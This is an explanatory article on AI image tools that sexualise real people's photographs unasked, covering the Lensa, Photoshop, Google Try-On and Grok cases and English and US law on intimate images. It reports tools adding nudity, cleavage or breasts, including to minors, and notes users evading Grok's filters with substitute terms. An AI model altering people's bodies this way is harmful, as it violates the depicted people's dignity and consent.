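# When AI photo apps sexualise real people without being asked

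## How face-insertion apps work and what counts as an intimate image

A face-insertion generator is a consumer tool that takes a photograph of a real person and generates a new picture or video showing that person. People use these tools to make portraits for job applications, create cartoon avatars, or see how a coat would look when worn. Sometimes the tools produce unrequested sexualisation, meaning that the new picture shows more skin than the photograph did, a larger chest, or a sexual pose, although the person who uploaded the photograph neither asked for this nor chose it.

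Most law and research on sexual images made with AI concerns people who set out to make them. Few would defend running a colleague's photograph through an app built to undress people. The case is harder to judge when an app sexualises a photograph without being asked, because the image may look the same but nobody decided to make it. Whether that lack of intent matters determines whether anyone did wrong and, if so, whether it was the user or the company that built the app.

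### From a photograph to a new picture

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture remains. A text description guides each step. A face-insertion generator adds face conditioning, which also guides the model with information from a photograph of a person, so that the output looks like that person.

Developers can insert a real person's face into an image in several ways. One is to train a small add-on to the model on photographs of that person. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) describes a popular add-on of this type, the LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which changes only a limited set of the model's weights and can be trained on consumer hardware from a few images. Other generators don't need this training. Instead, a separate network turns the face into a list of numbers,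 which the generator uses along with the text. Editing models take a whole photograph and an instruction and return an altered version. Inpainting regenerates one region of an image and leaves the rest unchanged, and a face swap puts one person's face onto an existing picture of somebody else.

In nearly all of these apps, the photograph determines only part of the image. A selfie provides the face and perhaps the shoulders. The model fills in the rest of the body, the clothing and the pose with whatever its training has made likely, and it can sexualise the person at this step without being asked.

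How much of the image the model has to make up depends on the product. Users of avatar packs upload a set of selfies and receive a batch of portraits in fixed styles. The best known is Lensa, whose users supplied their photographs and their gender. More than 17 million people downloaded it in the weeks after its avatar feature appeared in November 2022, according to The Wall Street Journal. Other products make business portraits in a similar way. Fortune (2023) reported that some young workers used Remini, a photo enhancer, to turn selfies into LinkedIn pictures instead of paying a photographer.

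Chatbots that edit photographs work from a typed request, so users can ask for any change they can describe. Other tools extend a picture beyond its frame. Given a head-and-shoulders portrait, they have to generate a torso and clothing for it.

Virtual clothes fitting shows a garment from a shop's catalogue on an image of the shopper's body. Google's Try-On tool needs only one photograph. In the United States this can be a selfie, from which the tool generates a digital version of the whole person. Google suggests that users enter their usual clothing size to make the body shape more accurate, but warns that the images may still get body shapes and personal features wrong. Providers can evidently restrict what their products do, since Google's tool does not support lingerie or bathing suits, and Google tells users not to upload photographs of children.

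Apps that animate a still photograph produce a clip a few seconds long. When the person in the clip turns or lifts an arm, the model has to generate parts of the body and clothing that the photograph didn't show. Many of these apps offer ready-made templates, which the user can select without typing a prompt.

### Depicted person, user, provider, platform

Four parties recur in these cases. The depicted person is the real person whose face appears in the output. The user uploads the photograph and starts the generation. The provider is the company that builds or offers the generator, often on top of a model that another company trained. The platform is the service where someone posts or shares the result.

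The user is often also the person depicted, as is normal with avatar packs, business portraits and virtual clothes fitting. This is easy to forget because public debate about sexual deepfakes assumes a perpetrator and a victim. When a woman uploads her own selfie and receives a nude, there is no such perpetrator, and the only other party is the company that runs the app.

The user and the depicted person can also be different people for innocent reasons. Google lets users upload a photograph of someone else if they have that person's permission, and makes users responsible for having it. Marie Claire's *AI Edited My Face Without Asking* describes how the writer's boyfriend uploaded a snapshot of her so that an AI tool could add a dalmatian on a leash. The tool added the dog but also "improved" her face, which neither of them had asked it to do.

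In July 2026 Meta, acting as both provider and platform, released a tool that did not require users to upload a photo. *Meta shuts down AI tool after backlash over public Instagram accounts* (Miller, 2026) reported that people could generate images by tagging a public Instagram account. The person depicted might never have opened the generator. Meta withdrew the feature on July 10, less than a week after launching Muse Image, the model behind it, according to AsiaOne's *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool* (2026).

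Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers publicly inside the social network X. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that making and posting a fake sexual image of a real person used to require a capable tool, a source photograph, a private session to generate the picture and a separate place to post it. On X, the photograph is often already there and the generated picture is itself a public post. A user who didn't ask for a sexual image may therefore have published one before having a chance to look at it.

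Some apps edit pictures without any user asking them to. In August 2026 the dating app Tinder suspended an experimental feature that had automatically edited some members' profile photographs. Creative Bloq quotes one member who found "someone else's teeth" in her picture. Tinder told members about the change and let them undo it, but only after the edited pictures had gone live. The edits were not sexual, but they show that a provider can start a generation itself, in which case there is no user intent to consider.

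### What the user asked for

The cases fall into three levels according to the user's intent. At the first, the user requested nothing sexual, only something like a headshot, a winter coat or a dog on a leash. At the second, the user chose a suggestive mode or garment, such as a "glamour" style or a swimsuit, but did not request nudity. At the third, the user requested nudity.

Unrequested sexualisation can occur at the mild end of the range and in the middle. A user who picks a swimsuit and gets a swimsuit has received what she chose, but if the picture comes back topless, she did not request the nudity.

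The scale records what the user asked for, which a company's logs can show, but not the user's motive. Fontana and colleagues cite an audit of 43 Grok incidents in which users used substitute terms to get past the safeguards. Harmless wording is therefore decent evidence of a harmless purpose, but not proof.

Their own data give some idea of how many cases fall in the middle of the scale. Between February 19 and March 27, 2026, they collected about two million public conversations with Grok and examined some 50,000 in which it had generated an image. About 3% contained what they call non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery, meaning AI-generated sexualised depictions of a real person produced or shared without consent. Fewer than half of these conversations (42.2%) involved a request to remove clothing or increase nudity. Requests for a sexualised outfit appeared in 54.1% and requests to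 enlarge a body part in 10.3% (one conversation could fall into several categories). The study doesn't cover the near end of the scale, because it counted a conversation only if the user had explicitly asked for such an image and Grok had complied. A harmless request with a sexual result would not have been counted.

Nudification apps, which are made or sold for undressing people in photographs, are at the far end of the range. Figures for their reach usually come from the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group that investigates large technology companies. For its report *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), published on October 19, researchers set up four accounts in the name of a 13-year-old American boy, two with Apple and two with Google. They searched the app stores and tested the first 15 apps from each search, using AI-generated photographs of women who do not exist.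 They found 135 apps that could undress the person in the picture or place her in a sexual video. Together these apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue.

Those figures need careful handling because the group's searches included general phrases such as "AI photo editor", "face swap" and "AI try on", and it listed apps that complied when a researcher asked them to undress someone, whatever they were built for. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) adds that the category included apps that could only add a bikini or lingerie, that the group did not state how many of the 135 could produce full nudity, and that Apple disputed the label for some of the editing apps. The download figures also include downloads by people who wanted the apps for ordinary edits, such as brightening a holiday picture.

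The same group's January 2026 report, *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, found 55 such apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, with 38 appearing in both, and 705 million downloads in total. The newer download total, nine months later, is eight times as high. Much of the increase probably reflects the wider search rather than greater use of apps to undress people, since the January search started from words like "nudify" and a list of suspect apps from the broadcaster CNBC.

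Little separates a nudification app from an ordinary one, and providers differ in their intent. Some plainly know what they are selling. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports on a network of more than 400 apps and websites that look like innocent tools but reveal a deepfake interface after installation. Other providers seem to have been careless. When the Tech Transparency Project confronted the Polish developer of a dress-up app in January, he replied that nobody had designed it for nudity, agreed that it "should not behave in this way" and issued an update. Such carelessness is common. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps by hand and got fake nudes from 109, Indicator reports; another 16 refused some attempts and allowed others. Eric Zeng, one of the researchers, told Indicator that the underlying models were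 not designed to avoid this use and that neither the developers nor the app stores were taking the necessary precautions.

Mai and colleagues explain that an app store cannot simply screen out apps that undress people, because the editing operations these apps rely on are individually harmless and common in legitimate editors. All of these tests measured only whether tools undress people on request, which is quite different from doing so unasked.

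### What laws mean by an intimate image

In most legal systems that use the term, an intimate image shows a real, identifiable person nude, partly nude or in a sexual act. Sexual images of children fall under separate, stricter laws, in which consent is irrelevant. Definitions of an intimate image otherwise differ, which matters a good deal for sexualised images that users didn't request, because many of them stop short of nudity.

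The law in England and Wales defines intimate images fairly broadly. For the offences of sharing an intimate image or threatening to share one, the Sexual Offences Act 2003 covers a picture that "shows, or appears to show" a person in a sexual act, doing something that a reasonable person would consider sexual, using the toilet, or with genitals, buttocks or breasts exposed. These body parts count as exposed if they are visible through wet or transparent clothing or covered only by underwear. The Act excludes images of things "of a kind ordinarily seen in public", which will usually include a person in a bikini. This exclusion does not apply to breastfeeding.

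The definition in US federal law is narrower. According to the statute's text as reproduced by PolicyRisk, the picture must show sexual conduct or an identifiable person whose genitals, anus, pubic area or (in a female past puberty) nipples are uncovered. The text refers to the depicted individual as someone "whose body appears" in the image. That wording suits photographs better than generated images, in which the body shown with the person's face belongs to no one. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 made it a federal crime in certain circumstances to publish intimate images online. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, the law borrows the older definition and extends it to "digital forgeries", which are intimate depictions of an identifiable person created or altered with AI.

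On the plain wording of the two statutes, and leaving aside pictures of sexual acts, common outputs sort roughly as follows.

| What the picture shows | England and Wales (sharing) | US federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Uncovered genitals or female nipples | Intimate | Intimate |
| Underwear only | Intimate | Not intimate |
| Breasts visible through transparent clothing | Intimate | Doubtful, as the text requires "uncovered" |
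| A bikini or a low-cut dress | Usually not intimate | Not intimate |
| An enlarged chest under ordinary clothes | Not intimate | Not intimate |

Some images in the lower rows could meet the English definition if a reasonable person would consider the pose sexual, but an altered body alone would not be enough. So a headshot app that gives an accountant a bigger bust and a plunging neckline has sexualised her without producing an intimate image under either country's definition. 404 Media's *Subtlefakes* reports that slightly altered, non-consensual AI images are spreading on X and that viewers find them much harder to spot than older fakes.

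The English provisions on sharing may also not cover stylised images. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 amends them to specify that a computer-made image counts if it "appears to be a photograph or film", and leaves the list of intimate states unchanged. These amendments were not in force when the Act received Royal Assent. A nude avatar in the style of an oil painting or a Japanese cartoon, which is typical of avatar packs, probably does not appear to be a photograph, however good the likeness.

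The two countries also differ over which acts they punish. England and Wales have legislated against both creating and sharing an intimate image of an adult without consent, Mai and colleagues note, while the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers distribution but not creation or possession. An unrequested nude that stays on the user's phone may therefore raise a question of criminal law in London but not under that Act in Chicago, though some American states go further.

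Researchers use the broader term "image-based sexual abuse" for making, taking, sharing or threatening to share intimate images of a person without consent. Fontana and colleagues apply it to "nude or sexual images", which includes the outfits and altered bodies that the statutes miss. The definition requires a lack of consent but no particular motive. It easily fits the colleague with the undressing app. It fits less easily when a woman uploads her own selfie for a business portrait and receives a nude, because she agreed to a picture, though not to that one, and no other person was involved when the app made it.

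## Documented cases of sexualised images that nobody requested

Since late 2022, users, journalists and an Australian politician have complained about sexualised pictures that AI tools produced from harmless or only mildly suggestive requests. The complaints concern an avatar app, a photo editor, a shopping tool and a video generator, each from a different company, so the problem is evidently not limited to one product.

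The figures in these cases describe what a few people received, so they can't show how often apps produce sexualised images that nobody requested. Most of the evidence comes from individual complaints and small tests by journalists, who often ran them because somebody had already complained. Journalists are also unlikely to write about an app that gives them only ordinary portraits.

### Lensa's avatars

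Lensa's customers uploaded 10 to 20 selfies, paid $5.99 and received 100 avatars in styles such as "fantasy" and "kawaii" (Japanese for "cute"), without writing any prompts. Polygon's *Lensa's viral AI art creations were bound to hypersexualize users* (2022) explains that the terms of service banned nude photographs and pictures of children. A customer who followed those terms had requested nothing sexual.

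Melissa Heikkilä, a reporter at MIT Technology Review, tried the app in December 2022 and received 100 avatars. Sixteen were topless, and another 14 put her in very skimpy clothing and overtly sexual poses. She has Asian heritage, and she got images of generic Asian women who seemed to come from anime or video games. A colleague with Chinese heritage had similar results. A white colleague got far fewer sexualised pictures, including only a couple of nudes.

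Heikkilä also ran her pictures through the app with the gender set to male. This comparison is more informative than the raw count because only the gender setting changed. The new portraits showed her clothed and in neutral poses, several times in a white coat that could have been a doctor's or a chef's. In her newsletter for MIT Technology Review (2022), she added that she could finally recognise herself. She mentioned in her article, but not in the newsletter, that the male setting also produced some female nudes. She gave no count for the male pictures, so the size of the difference is unknown.

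Dozens of other users, mostly women, made the same complaint on Twitter, according to Business Insider's *Lensa AI's owner says the company's face-changing tech can be tricked* (2022). Some understandably feared that the app had gone through other photographs on their phones, since they had received nudes of themselves without uploading any.

Olivia Snow, a research fellow at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote in Wired that she had received "several fully nude results despite uploading only headshots" (quoted in CyberGhost's *Lensa App's Magic Avatars Sparks Controversy Over Sexualized Results*). The app also sexualised photographs she submitted of herself as a child. When a Jezebel reporter asked about her findings, Lensa's maker, Prisma Labs, replied that Snow had "explicitly and intentionally violated" its terms of use. The terms forbade pictures of children but not headshots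 of adults, so the reply does not account for the nudes received by customers who had followed the rules.

Prisma's chief executive, Andrey Usoltsev, told TechCrunch that such images "can't be produced accidentally" and that it took "intentional misconduct", such as uploading nudes, to provoke them. According to Business Insider's account of the same interview, he also conceded that the technology could behave unpredictably and said the company warned users about the potential content. That warning seems inconsistent with his claim that users could only produce such images on purpose.

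Other statements from Prisma fit the accident theory better than its chief executive's did. A spokesperson told Heikkilä that "sporadic sexualization" happened to people of all genders, and blamed the unfiltered internet data behind Stable Diffusion, the openly available image model that Lensa ran on. The spokesperson said that neither Prisma nor the model's developer, Stability AI, could have consciously built in a bias. Polygon reports that Lensa's FAQ also acknowledged the model's biases. A Stability AI spokesperson, however, told Heikkilä that the original model came with a safety filter that would have removed these pictures, and that Lensa did not appear to have used it. If that is right, Prisma could have stopped many of the nudes without knowing why the model produced them.

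On December 13, 2022, Prisma announced that it had adjusted the model to make nude avatars less likely and added a second layer to blur any nudity that still appeared. Polygon's reporter, who is Taiwanese and white, uploaded 19 photographs that day and received 100 avatars. None was nude, though one gave her what she called "random cleavage".

This looks like a large improvement on Heikkilä's 16 nudes, but one batch cannot establish it, because results had differed so much from person to person. If each picture has the same independent chance of being nude, a batch of 100 with no nudes would almost never occur at Heikkilä's rate of 16%. At 2%, roughly her white colleague's rate if that batch was also 100, about 13% of batches would contain no nudes even without a new filter (0.98^100 ≈ 0.13). The filter may well have worked, but confirming that would require running the same faces through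 the app before and after the change.

Polygon also asked how many avatars the app had produced in total, and Prisma declined to answer.

### Photographs that needed to be longer

Lensa's customers had asked for new pictures of themselves, but in January 2024 a graphics department in Melbourne only wanted to change the shape of an existing photograph.

Nine News used a photograph of Georgie Purcell, a member of the state parliament of Victoria, Australia, in a story on duck hunting. She later posted the broadcast version next to the original. She wore a white dress in the original, but the broadcast version showed her with a larger bust and a top that bared her midriff. She wrote that she couldn't imagine this happening to a male MP.

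The broadcaster Nine apologised. Its news director in Melbourne, Hugh Nailon, said staff had resized an online image and that "automation by Photoshop created an image that was not consistent with the original", according to PetaPixel's *News Station Blames Photoshop for 'Sexist' Edit of Female Politician* (2024). Nine later told ABC News that the change to the politician's midriff occurred with Photoshop's generative expand feature, according to a post on Adobe's user forum (2024). The feature extends a picture beyond its frame. It needs no text prompt, as T.J. Thomson, a lecturer in visual communication, noted in an article for the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making.

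The result depends heavily on how the photograph was cropped. Thomson told RMIT University, where he teaches, that when the starting picture shows Purcell from head to hips, the tool continues the dress. A picture that stops at the neck or mid-torso leaves far more for the software to fill in.

Adobe, which makes Photoshop, responded much as Prisma had, by pointing to the user. It said any changes to the image "would have required human intervention and approval". Many outlets took this as a rebuttal. One sceptic told The Guardian that the software does nothing by itself and that somebody must have selected the top and told the software to shorten it, a comment that Cyber Daily repeats.

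Cam Wilson, a journalist at the Australian news site Crikey, noticed that Adobe had not contradicted Nine. A person obviously chose the tool, accepted the result and put it on air, but may not have asked for a bare midriff. Adobe's statement does not distinguish between approving a picture and requesting it.

Wilson then tested whether the software could have done what Nine described. He installed a fresh copy of Photoshop on a new account and used photographs of three male politicians (Anthony Albanese, Peter Dutton and Adam Bandt) and three female politicians (Purcell, Pauline Hanson and Jacinta Allan). Each picture stopped just below the chest, and some showed formal clothes while others showed casual ones. He left the prompt empty, had the software generate the lower half of the body and looked at the first three suggestions.

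The software always generated suits for the men in suits, and jeans or other full-length trousers for the men in T-shirts. For every woman, it suggested something more revealing. It added bikini briefs or very small shorts to a cropped photograph of Purcell that appeared to be the one Nine had used, and briefs to Allan's professional headshot. Hanson appeared once in a short dress and once with a bare midriff and sports tights. Only one picture of a woman, Allan in a blouse, produced trousers. Crikey did not publish the revealing images, to avoid further harm.

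Wilson rightly called his experiment "far from scientific", as he made few attempts with few people. He also noted that formal clothing differs between men and women. A man's suit jacket nearly always goes with trousers, while a woman's jacket may go with a skirt, so a short dress is weak evidence of sexualisation. That difference does not explain briefs under a party leader's headshot, though. The tests cannot prove what happened at Nine, but they make its account believable.

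Purcell told The Guardian that women have to deal with the sexualisation that comes with "having images leaked, distorted and AI-generated", a remark reproduced in DIYPhotography's *News channel Photoshops a politician into skimpier outfit*. Her objection would stand even if Nine's explanation is true. The picture would probably not count as an intimate image under the English or American definition, because neither lists a bare midriff.

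Later in 2024, Elizabeth Laraki, a designer who had worked at Google, was due to speak at Upscale Conf, which Mashable India's *'Edited Photo To Unbutton My Blouse'* (2024) describes as an AI conference. She saw an advertisement for it with a photograph of her in which her blouse seemed to be open further than she remembered, with a hint of a bra underneath. She checked the original photograph and found no bra in it.

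The organiser told Laraki that the woman who ran the conference's social media had used an AI tool to lengthen the photograph to fit the space. The tool had generated the lower part of the picture, including the unbuttoned blouse. Hindustan Times' *'Made up a bra'* (2024) took this account from Laraki's post on X, so the organiser's explanation is second-hand. According to *Incident 820* in the AI Incident Database, a public register of harm involving AI, the organiser apologised promptly and took the picture down. The database lists the tool's developer as unknown.

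In both cases the user wanted only a larger image, so these cases are at the mild end of the scale. Unlike with Lensa, however, the consequences fell on someone other than the user. A Lensa customer could delete an embarrassing avatar before anyone else saw it, but Purcell and Laraki did not generate the images of themselves and saw them only after someone else had made them public.

### Google's Try It On

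Someone who extends a photograph wants the clothes to stay as they are, but a virtual fitting room is meant to change them, which makes it harder to say which parts of the result the user requested.

Google introduced its try-on tool in May 2025 as a limited experiment in Search Labs, its platform for testing unfinished features. Users uploaded a full-length photograph and clicked on a garment. Within days, reporters at The Atlantic had tried it on photographs of famous people, including J. D. Vance, Sam Altman, Abraham Lincoln and Pope Leo XIV. The tool had little trouble with men's shirts and suits. The Atlantic's *Google's New AI Puts Breasts on Minors* (2025) reports that when the reporters chose women's clothes for the same men, the tool gave them breasts, with plain T-shirts as well as low-cut and mesh tops. In photographs of women, it repeatedly enhanced the cleavage or added breasts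 that the original had not shown. When the reporters put Angela Merkel, the former German chancellor, in an almost transparent top, the tool added a black bra and a generated chest.

Some of these results are better evidence of unrequested sexualisation than others. Someone who selects a transparent top has asked for a picture that shows the chest or underwear, so Merkel's picture belongs in the middle of the scale. The T-shirt picture is better evidence, because a shopper who picks a T-shirt has not asked for a different body.

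Timothy Beck Werth, an editor, was more forgiving in Mashable's *I tried Google's new 'Try it on' AI shopping tool* (2025). He found the tool's pictures close to his dressing-room selfies in the same shirts, though it tended to make him slimmer. When he tried a low-cut pink dress, the tool removed most of his shirt and generated chest hair, which he judged mortifyingly accurate. When he tried a women's sweater, it added some padding at the chest. Werth thought that Google could hardly forbid men to try on dresses and that almost any image generator would produce similar results.

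The tool also slimmed his waist. Two months later, Fortune (2025) found that it "shaved several pounds off" the magazine's own testers without being asked. The tool was altering bodies generally, and larger breasts were one of the alterations.

Most seriously, the tool also added breasts to photographs of minors. Werth notes that the reporters had used pictures of themselves when they were under age and had broken Google's rules by uploading them. Google did not make that argument in its statement to Mashable. It said it had "strong protections" that blocked sensitive categories of clothing and uploads of "clearly identifiable minors", and admitted that the tool "won't always get it right". The words "clearly identifiable" are important because many teenagers of 16 or 17 could pass for adults in a photograph.

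Google's response was more sensible than Prisma's first answer, as it neither denied the results nor accused the testers of misconduct. But Google treated the results as ordinary errors of an experimental product, and the product soon stopped being experimental. Google opened it to shoppers across the United States in July 2025, and Danielle Buckley (2025) announced the Australian launch that October in *You can now virtually try on clothes and shoes*.

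The tool already blocked lingerie and bathing suits when The Atlantic's reporters tested it, so the block was not a response to the magazine. In its published rules, Google otherwise invites shoppers to search for "any top, bottom, or dress", with no exception for low-cut or transparent ones.

### Grok Imagine's "spicy" setting

In August 2025 xAI released Grok Imagine, which generates pictures from text and turns them into short videos. It offered several preset styles for the videos, including one called "spicy".

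In *Grok's 'spicy' video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025), The Verge reporter Jess Weatherbed described asking Grok for pictures of the singer Taylor Swift celebrating at a music festival. She received more than 30, several of which already showed Swift in revealing clothes. She picked one of Swift in a skirt and halter top, chose the "spicy" style and, on her first attempt, got a video of Swift topless. Some of her other clips were only suggestive, but several showed Swift removing most of her clothing.

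This case is in the middle of the scale. Weatherbed's request for the picture was harmless, but she then chose a setting with a suggestive name, and a user who does that should expect a provocative video. She had not asked for nudity, though, and it isn't clear from the name whether the setting includes it.

When Weatherbed asked the picture generator directly for nudes, of Swift or of people in general, she got blank squares. xAI's rules also banned pornographic depictions of real people. The company had evidently anticipated such requests and blocked them in one part of the product, but a user who only picked a style from a menu could still receive a nude video. This makes it awkward to judge the case by what the user intended.

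The model produced Swift's likeness from her name, without an uploaded photograph, so this was not strictly face insertion, and most private individuals could not have ended up in such a video in the same way. On August 11, a coalition of consumer groups tested the tool with uploaded photographs. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) reports that the tool did not offer the "spicy" option for real photographs but still made nude videos from pictures it had generated itself. The feature was limited to paying subscribers when Weatherbed tested it, but xAI made it free to everyone from August 7.

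xAI's owner, Elon Musk, offered no explanation at first. He had not publicly addressed the report and spent the day encouraging people to share what they had made with the tool, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's AI made fake Taylor Swift nudes* (2025). He also said that users had generated more than 34 million images within days of the launch. Nobody outside the company knows how many of those showed a real person, or how many led to nude videos that the user had not asked for.

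The next large controversy over Grok, in the last week of December 2025 and in January 2026, was about people who deliberately used it to alter photographs of others. Most of the people in the photographs were women under 30, according to an analysis cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Between Grok, Trump, and RFK Jr. it's a dangerous time* (2026).

### Unrequested changes in 2026

Several reports from 2026 describe tools that changed people's appearance without being asked, though not in a sexual way. In *I Asked AI to Add a Dog to My Photo*, Mischa Anouk Smith (2026) wrote that AI had also "improved" her face when it added a dalmatian. In October, Rhiannon Morgan, who has a rare skin condition, found that an AI edit of a workplace photograph had removed the visible signs of it. Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026) reports that BBC Wales then ran tests in which several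 AI tools removed visible differences from people's pictures.

In these cases, as in the older ones, the user asks for one change and the tool makes another to the person's body or face, though here the unrequested change is not sexual. The cases show that current products still make unrequested changes, but not how often those changes are sexual.

The largest chatbots turn down some direct requests. On October 1, 2026, The Guardian published a test in which its reporter Johana Bhuiyan asked AI assistants to remove clothing from a picture of a woman who does not exist. SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) recounts that ChatGPT and Grok both declined to remove her dress, although Grok then offered a "less explicit version" that might replace the dress with underwear. Such refusals would not have helped Purcell or Laraki, because the people who edited those photographs made no request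 that a chatbot could have refused.

Both assistants did remove the woman's hijab. ChatGPT said that this changed a head covering, whereas removing the dress would expose her body. It later acknowledged that exposing the hair of someone who wears a hijab can be "a meaningful violation of privacy or religious practice". Google's Gemini first refused to remove the hijab without consent, but uncovered the woman's hair when Bhuiyan asked it to make her look more "western". The journalists who tested Lensa and Photoshop looked for bare skin, cleavage and underwear, so they would probably have recorded a portrait as ordinary if it had uncovered a Muslim woman's hair without being asked.

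## The view that intent is what makes the wrong

Prisma blamed Lensa's nudes on "intentional misconduct" by its customers, and Adobe answered the complaint about Georgie Purcell's picture by pointing out that a person must have approved it. Both replies depend on the view that a sexualised image is wrong because somebody chose to make it. On that view, the blame belongs to people who set out to undress someone, and a user who asked for an ordinary picture has done nothing wrong, whatever the app returned.

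Companies have an obvious interest in this view, but criminal law works in roughly the same way, and the arguments for the view are much older than image generators.

### Why a choice matters

In 1952 the US Supreme Court overturned Joe Morissette's conviction for stealing government property. He had collected spent bomb casings on an air force range and sold them as scrap, thinking the military had abandoned them. The Court called the link between crime and intention "no provincial or transient notion". Morissette took the casings on purpose, but he did not mean to take anything that belonged to somebody else. A user who presses "generate" for a birthday card and receives a nude is in much the same position, because he meant to make a picture but did not mean to make a nude.

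In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart gave a reason why intent should matter. If the law punishes people only for what they choose to do, they can avoid punishment by choosing to obey. If accidentally generating a nude were a crime, photo app users would lose that control. They can't see what the model will add until it has added it, so they could safely avoid punishment only by never uploading a picture of another person.

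Such a crime would also discourage people from reporting the fault, because a user who told the provider what had happened, or warned the friend in the picture, would be confessing.

Deliberate harm also reveals an attitude towards the victim that accidental harm does not. P.F. Strawson observed in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) that if someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt far more. A woman who learns that a colleague ran her photograph through an undressing app finds out how he regards her. If he was only trying to make a birthday card and deleted the sexualised image in embarrassment, what she learns is mostly about the app.

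On this view, people who seek such images can't excuse themselves by saying that the model did the drawing or that their wording was innocent. A user who writes in euphemisms to get past a filter has made the same choice as one who asks outright.

### Companies that blame misuse

X's safety team gave the companies' version of this view on November 23, 2026, in reply to consumer-protection suits that Virginia and Oregon had brought over Grok. In the statement, quoted in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026), the team said that people who tried to make sexual images of minors with Grok Imagine "did so by deliberately violating our Terms of Service" and worked hard to get around its safeguards. It said these people "should be prosecuted to the fullest extent of the law".

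X had taken the same position in January. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reported that X's safety team blamed users for prompting Grok to generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and did not apologise for how Grok worked. Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* quotes a post in which Elon Musk warned that users who made illegal material with Grok would face the same penalties as people who uploaded it.

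On July 14, 2026, xAI acted on that warning and sued one of its users in a federal court in Texas. The defendant is a South Carolina man whom police arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Brittain (2026), in *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'*, reports that the company accuses him of uploading non-sexual photographs of adults and children and trying to turn them into explicit images. It wants damages and a permanent ban on his use of Grok. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what Grok makes*, describes the suit as apparently the first by an AI company against a user over what its system produced. Microsoft sued a group in 2024 for abusing its image generator, but Tech Brew notes that Microsoft alleged stolen access keys and hacking, and that there is no evidence of hacking in the xAI case.

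If the allegations are true, the man is clearly guilty on any view. Figures in the complaint also suggest that deliberate misuse is common. xAI says that in 2026 it suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, leading to at least 244 arrests. Dupré adds that, according to the center, more than 90% of xAI's referrals lacked the information needed to act on them. If xAI wants offenders prosecuted, it could start by including that information.

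None of these figures concerns users who asked for nothing sexual, and xAI's account of its product does not fit those users well. Tech Brew quotes the complaint as calling Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control", but The Verge's reporter had little control when she picked a preset and Grok depicted Taylor Swift topless. In a January 2026 post reproduced in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026), Musk wrote that, with adult content enabled, Grok is supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans (not real ones)". Whether Grok depicts a real person topless therefore depends partly on whether it can tell real people from imaginary ones, and xAI is responsible for that.

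Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User*, says he has long argued that users, rather than platforms, should be liable for what they do with a tool. He still thought it wrong for xAI to sue a user over a use that xAI's owner had joked about and promoted, while leaving its own part in building the tool out of the complaint.

### What the offences require

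The mental element of an offence is what a person must have intended, known or recklessly ignored to be guilty of it. The main laws on sexual deepfakes differ considerably in the mental element they require.

The English law matters most here because it can apply even if only the user ever sees the image. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added a creation offence to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, in force since February 6, 2026. A person commits it if he "intentionally creates a purported intimate image of another person" who does not consent, and he "does not reasonably believe" that she does. A purported intimate image looks like a photograph or film of an adult in an intimate state but isn't, or isn't only, a real photograph or film of that person.

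The offence requires no bad motive, though an earlier draft required one. Lord Ponsonby's proposed amendment, printed in the UK Parliament's papers on the *Data (Use and Access) Bill*, required "the intention of causing B alarm, distress or humiliation". An alternative version, also in Parallel Parliament's copy of the debate, covered images made for sexual gratification. Parliament dropped both requirements, so someone who deliberately makes a nude image of a colleague out of curiosity about the software can now be guilty.

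"Intent" can mean a deliberate act or a bad purpose, and the English offence requires only the deliberate act. On the natural reading, "intentionally" applies to the whole description of the act, so the user must have meant to create an *intimate* image. If a court decided that he need only have meant to create an image, he could still plead a "reasonable excuse", but he would have to prove it.

A companion offence covers anyone who "intentionally requests" such an image without consent, even if no image results. A request can be "in general or specific terms" and includes any act that "could reasonably be taken to be a request", such as accepting an offer. Choosing a suggestive preset for a friend's photograph might come close to being a request. However, the section describes requests addressed to persons, and it is unclear whether a prompt typed into an app qualifies.

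The U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to "knowingly publish a digital forgery" of an identifiable adult without consent if the publication "is intended to cause harm" or "causes harm, including psychological, financial, or reputational harm". Because actual harm is enough, prosecutors don't have to prove that the publisher intended it. The Act exempts matters of public concern and anything the person voluntarily exposed in public or commercially. These provisions took effect when the Act became law in May 2025, according to *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025).

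The Congressional Research Service points out that the Act defines neither "knowingly" nor "publish". In a 1994 child pornography case, the Supreme Court read "knowingly" as covering what the material showed as well as the act of sending it. If courts read the Act the same way, someone who posts a picture without noticing that it is a nude has not committed the offence.

Oddly, prosecutors must prove more under the Act when the image shows a minor. They must then show that the defendant intended to "abuse, humiliate, harass, or degrade the minor" or had a sexual purpose. For the worst images, they can still use the stricter federal laws on child sexual abuse material.

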